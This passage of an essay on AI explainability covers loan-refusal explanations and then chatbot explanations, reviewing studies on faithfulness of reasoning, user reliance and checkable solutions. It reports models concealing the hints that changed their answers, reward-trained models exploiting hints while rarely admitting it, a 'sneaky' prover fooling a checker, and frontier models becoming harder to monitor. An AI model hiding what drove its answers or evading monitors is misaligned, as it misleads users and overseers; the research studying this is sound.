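These safeguards protect the bank and its depositors better than they protect an applicant. A circuit breaker won't stop a model that is working normally but using the wrong figure for her salary, and a supervisor's waiver wouldn't cancel her rights under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the GDPR. The proposal therefore suits capital calculations and fraud detection better than decisions to refuse people credit.

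### Reasons owed to the applicant

Under the legal argument for explanations, a lender owes one to the person it refuses. The CFPB's circular cites two purposes that courts and Congress have given for the American rule. Creditors who know they must explain their decisions have less opportunity to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. An explanation can serve both purposes even if it makes the applicant trust the lender less. Consumers' reluctance to pay for an explainable AI assistant has little bearing on this duty.

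Those who favour accuracy reply that a more accurate model also treats applicants better. Evite and colleagues cite a study by Berg and colleagues, who found that traces of online behaviour, such as a person's email provider, predicted repayment at least as well as credit bureau scores. Berg and colleagues also found that these traces improved access to credit for people whom lenders had underserved. The card model in Asia let its bank increase its number of card customers by 40% while staying within the level of risk it had accepted. That growth is good evidence that the bank benefited, but it doesn't show how many of the new customers were better off.

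Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay. A readable model wrongly refuses 60 of the 800, while a black box that can't give accurate reasons wrongly refuses 45. The readable model's reasons make up for its 15 extra wrong refusals only if at least a quarter of the 60 applicants use them to get their refusals reversed. That is plausible if most of the wrong refusals come from errors in applicants' records, but unlikely if most come from wrong predictions based on accurate records, since an applicant can't prove that she would have repaid.

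The reply is therefore strong when the gain in accuracy is large and few refusals result from correctable mistakes. But those 15 extra loans don't help an applicant whom the black box refuses because of an incorrect salary figure. She can't discover the mistake, and neither can a court. If the bank had discriminated against her, the accuracy figure wouldn't show it.

Lenders seldom face so stark a choice with tables of financial data. They can often use a readable model that is nearly as accurate, or a tree-based model whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly. They can still legally weigh accuracy against ease of understanding, for instance when deciding how complex a model to use or how much detail to add to a letter. But American lenders can't leave out a true reason, even if giving it would make people trust them less. If a bank's model rejects an applicant mainly because of her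 email provider, the bank has to tell her that, however arbitrary it sounds.

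## Chatbots: explanations written by the system itself

A chatbot writes its own explanations, whereas a bank needs a separate method such as SHAP to find out why its model refused someone, and must then put the numbers into words. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text one word or part of a word at a time, and usually gives reasons for an answer even when nobody asks. These reasons cost almost nothing extra to produce, and they do well on NIST's meaningful principle because they are easy to read. Their explanation accuracy is in doubt, however, because a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

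For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took 12 factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each question was correct, and also why the incorrect answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph of supporting reasons for each of the 24 answers.

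### Reasons written before and after an answer

When a chatbot gives its answer before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the answer. They are a post-hoc explanation, even though the same model wrote both. They may still be good reasons to believe the answer, just as someone who answers a quiz question from memory can later find good evidence for the answer in an encyclopedia.

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer, and a reader may be seeing part of the process that produced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written reasoning on some tasks and much less on others.

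In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin examined models' internal activity before the models had written any reasoning. Using this activity to predict whether a model would use a hint in the question was about as accurate as having another language model predict it after reading all of the reasoning. At least some of what determines an answer can therefore be in place before the explanation begins. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may also be no explanation to read.

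Many users don't distinguish between reasons for an answer and an account of how the model reached it. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its responses as an at least partly true account of how it had worked, especially when it listed steps or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT had learned to give "answers that look like an explanation".

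### Testing explanations with a planted hint

A model's real reasoning process may be too complex for anyone to determine, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore create cases in which they know one of the influences on the answer:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
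3. If it switches to that answer, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

A model might switch its answer from A to C because of a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If its explanation then argues for C from physics and doesn't mention the professor, it omits the reason for the switch.

According to Young, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that when hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length was not a sign of completeness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

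Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate depended on the kind of hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but had no strong relationship with model size.

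| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

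The models' explanations were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to mention social pressure. This is a drawback for ordinary users, who rarely give a chatbot improperly obtained answers but often tell it what they or an expert think.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but his higher figures don't show that models became more honest after 2025. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that he counted acknowledgments more generously.

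The rate depends heavily on the counting method. For the main figures, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% with the first method and 97.3% with the second. The reasoning evidently often mentioned the professor without making clear that his opinion had decided the answer.

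Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero.

All of these rates apply to hints that researchers planted, so they don't show what share of everyday explanations are accurate. A model could mention every hint and still leave out other influences. Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues have argued that incomplete reasoning can still be useful to people who monitor a model for dangerous behaviour, because it may reveal a bad plan even if it omits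 other things. But a borrower who has been refused a loan needs an explanation that includes the actual reason.

### Longer explanations and users' confidence

An explanation that misdescribes the model's process could still help users decide whether to believe the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions of widely varying difficulty, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

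The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, but didn't show this to participants. They used AUC, as in the pneumonia study, to measure how well the models' confidence and the participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

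The experiment also varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

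The statement of confidence had a strong effect of its own: "not sure" lowered people's estimates and "sure" raised them. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result is promising, but it comes from selecting cases after the experiment, and no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

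Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they were no more accurate when its wording matched its confidence. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can check it or ask an expert.

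### Explanations compared with sources

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each and let them look things up. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation from ChatGPT, three links to sources, both, or neither.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is their average accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

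| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both, much as they had in experiments with earlier systems. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

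Participants couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones by reading them. When Theta gave no sources, they rated how well it justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation or sources, 65% wanted to ask one, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

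Whether a chatbot should show explanations along with its sources depends on its accuracy. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people kept agreeing with it at the same rates, they would be right about 74% of the time with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. If Theta were right less than about 57% of the time, people would do better with sources alone. Most chatbots that people use for factual questions are probably much more accurate than that, so removing their explanations could make users less accurate overall, even if it helped them reject the chatbots' mistakes.

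Links help only if people use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people click more. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots sometimes invent sources or cite ones that don't support their claims.

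Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone who divided the two numbers would have found that Brazil's share is just under half. People still agreed with the three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three such questions, the difference could partly be due to the questions themselves.

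### The cost of solutions that people can check

For explanations to help people catch mistakes, developers may have to train models to write ones that people can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment that measured how much accuracy models lose when trained this way. The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, repeated the work in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

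The researchers then showed solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained this way as on those from a less heavily trained model.

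Kirchner and colleagues also tried training a model to be checkable. They used a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the computing behind it, as a stand-in for a human checker. The training repeated two steps:

1. The small model learned to predict which solutions were correct.
2. The large model learned to write solutions that the small one would accept. In a "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect ones.

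The sneaky solutions went into the small model's next round of training, so the same trick stopped working. In one problem, a girl is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and the girl's father is five times as old as the girl. The sneaky solution multiplied by five both times and made the father 75 instead of 45. As the rounds went on, the small model became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly.

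This model's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's, but its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy given up for checkable answers a "legibility tax". They distinguish being able to check an answer from explaining how a model reasoned, because a reader can verify a solution without knowing how the model found it.

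Whether checkability is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many mistakes readers miss. In a hypothetical example, the starting model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and readers miss a tenth of its wrong solutions, so four mistakes get through. A model trained only for correct answers gets 10 wrong, but its solutions are harder to read and readers miss a fifth of the wrong ones, so two get through. The checkable model has half the gain in accuracy and gets 25 wrong, and readers miss a tenth of them, so two or three get through. On these figures, the model trained only for correct answers is slightly safer. But in the experiment, readability fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where mistakes are most common. If readers missed two fifths of that model's wrong solutions, four would get through and the checkable model would be safer.

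The experiment covered only simple maths with known answers, and readers given more than 45 seconds might have done better. The method also worked poorly when the checking model was as large as the one it checked, or 10,000 times smaller. Kirchner and colleagues thought their result might overstate the trade-off, because the model had to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for readers.

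*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this idea by first training a solver purely for correctness, then training a "translator" to put its solution into a checkable form while keeping its answer. This could preserve the solver's accuracy, but it requires running another model. A reader could check the mathematics in the translated solution, but the translation would be a post-hoc explanation and might not show how the solver had worked.

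### Growing use despite negative opinions

NIST warned in its 2020 draft that suspicion of AI could slow its acceptance by society. Chatbots have spread widely although many people dislike AI. Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, reports a Pew survey in which only 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact, even as they used chatbots more than ever.

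*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random. All five found more negative views than positive, but the margin depended on the question. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm.

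Opinion has changed unevenly as use has grown. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, reported by Semafor, attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026, when nearly four in ten people thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

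Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a similar contrast between countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealthy countries differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

These findings support the Center for Data Innovation's view that people adopt products for reasons other than a good opinion of the technology. A chatbot can become popular because it is useful and cheap, even if most people worry about AI. But the surveys mostly asked about AI's effects on society, and a person can rely on a chatbot to translate a letter while worrying that AI will take her job. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, nearly eight in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, and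 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Better explanations of a chatbot's answers would do little to ease either concern.

The growth of chatbots also isn't evidence that people will adopt systems without explanations, because chatbots give reasons for most of their answers. Those reasons may be part of their appeal. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without an explanation. To find out how much explanations contribute to adoption, a company could randomly assign customers to use the same chatbot with or without explanations, then record who kept using it and how often they accepted its mistakes.
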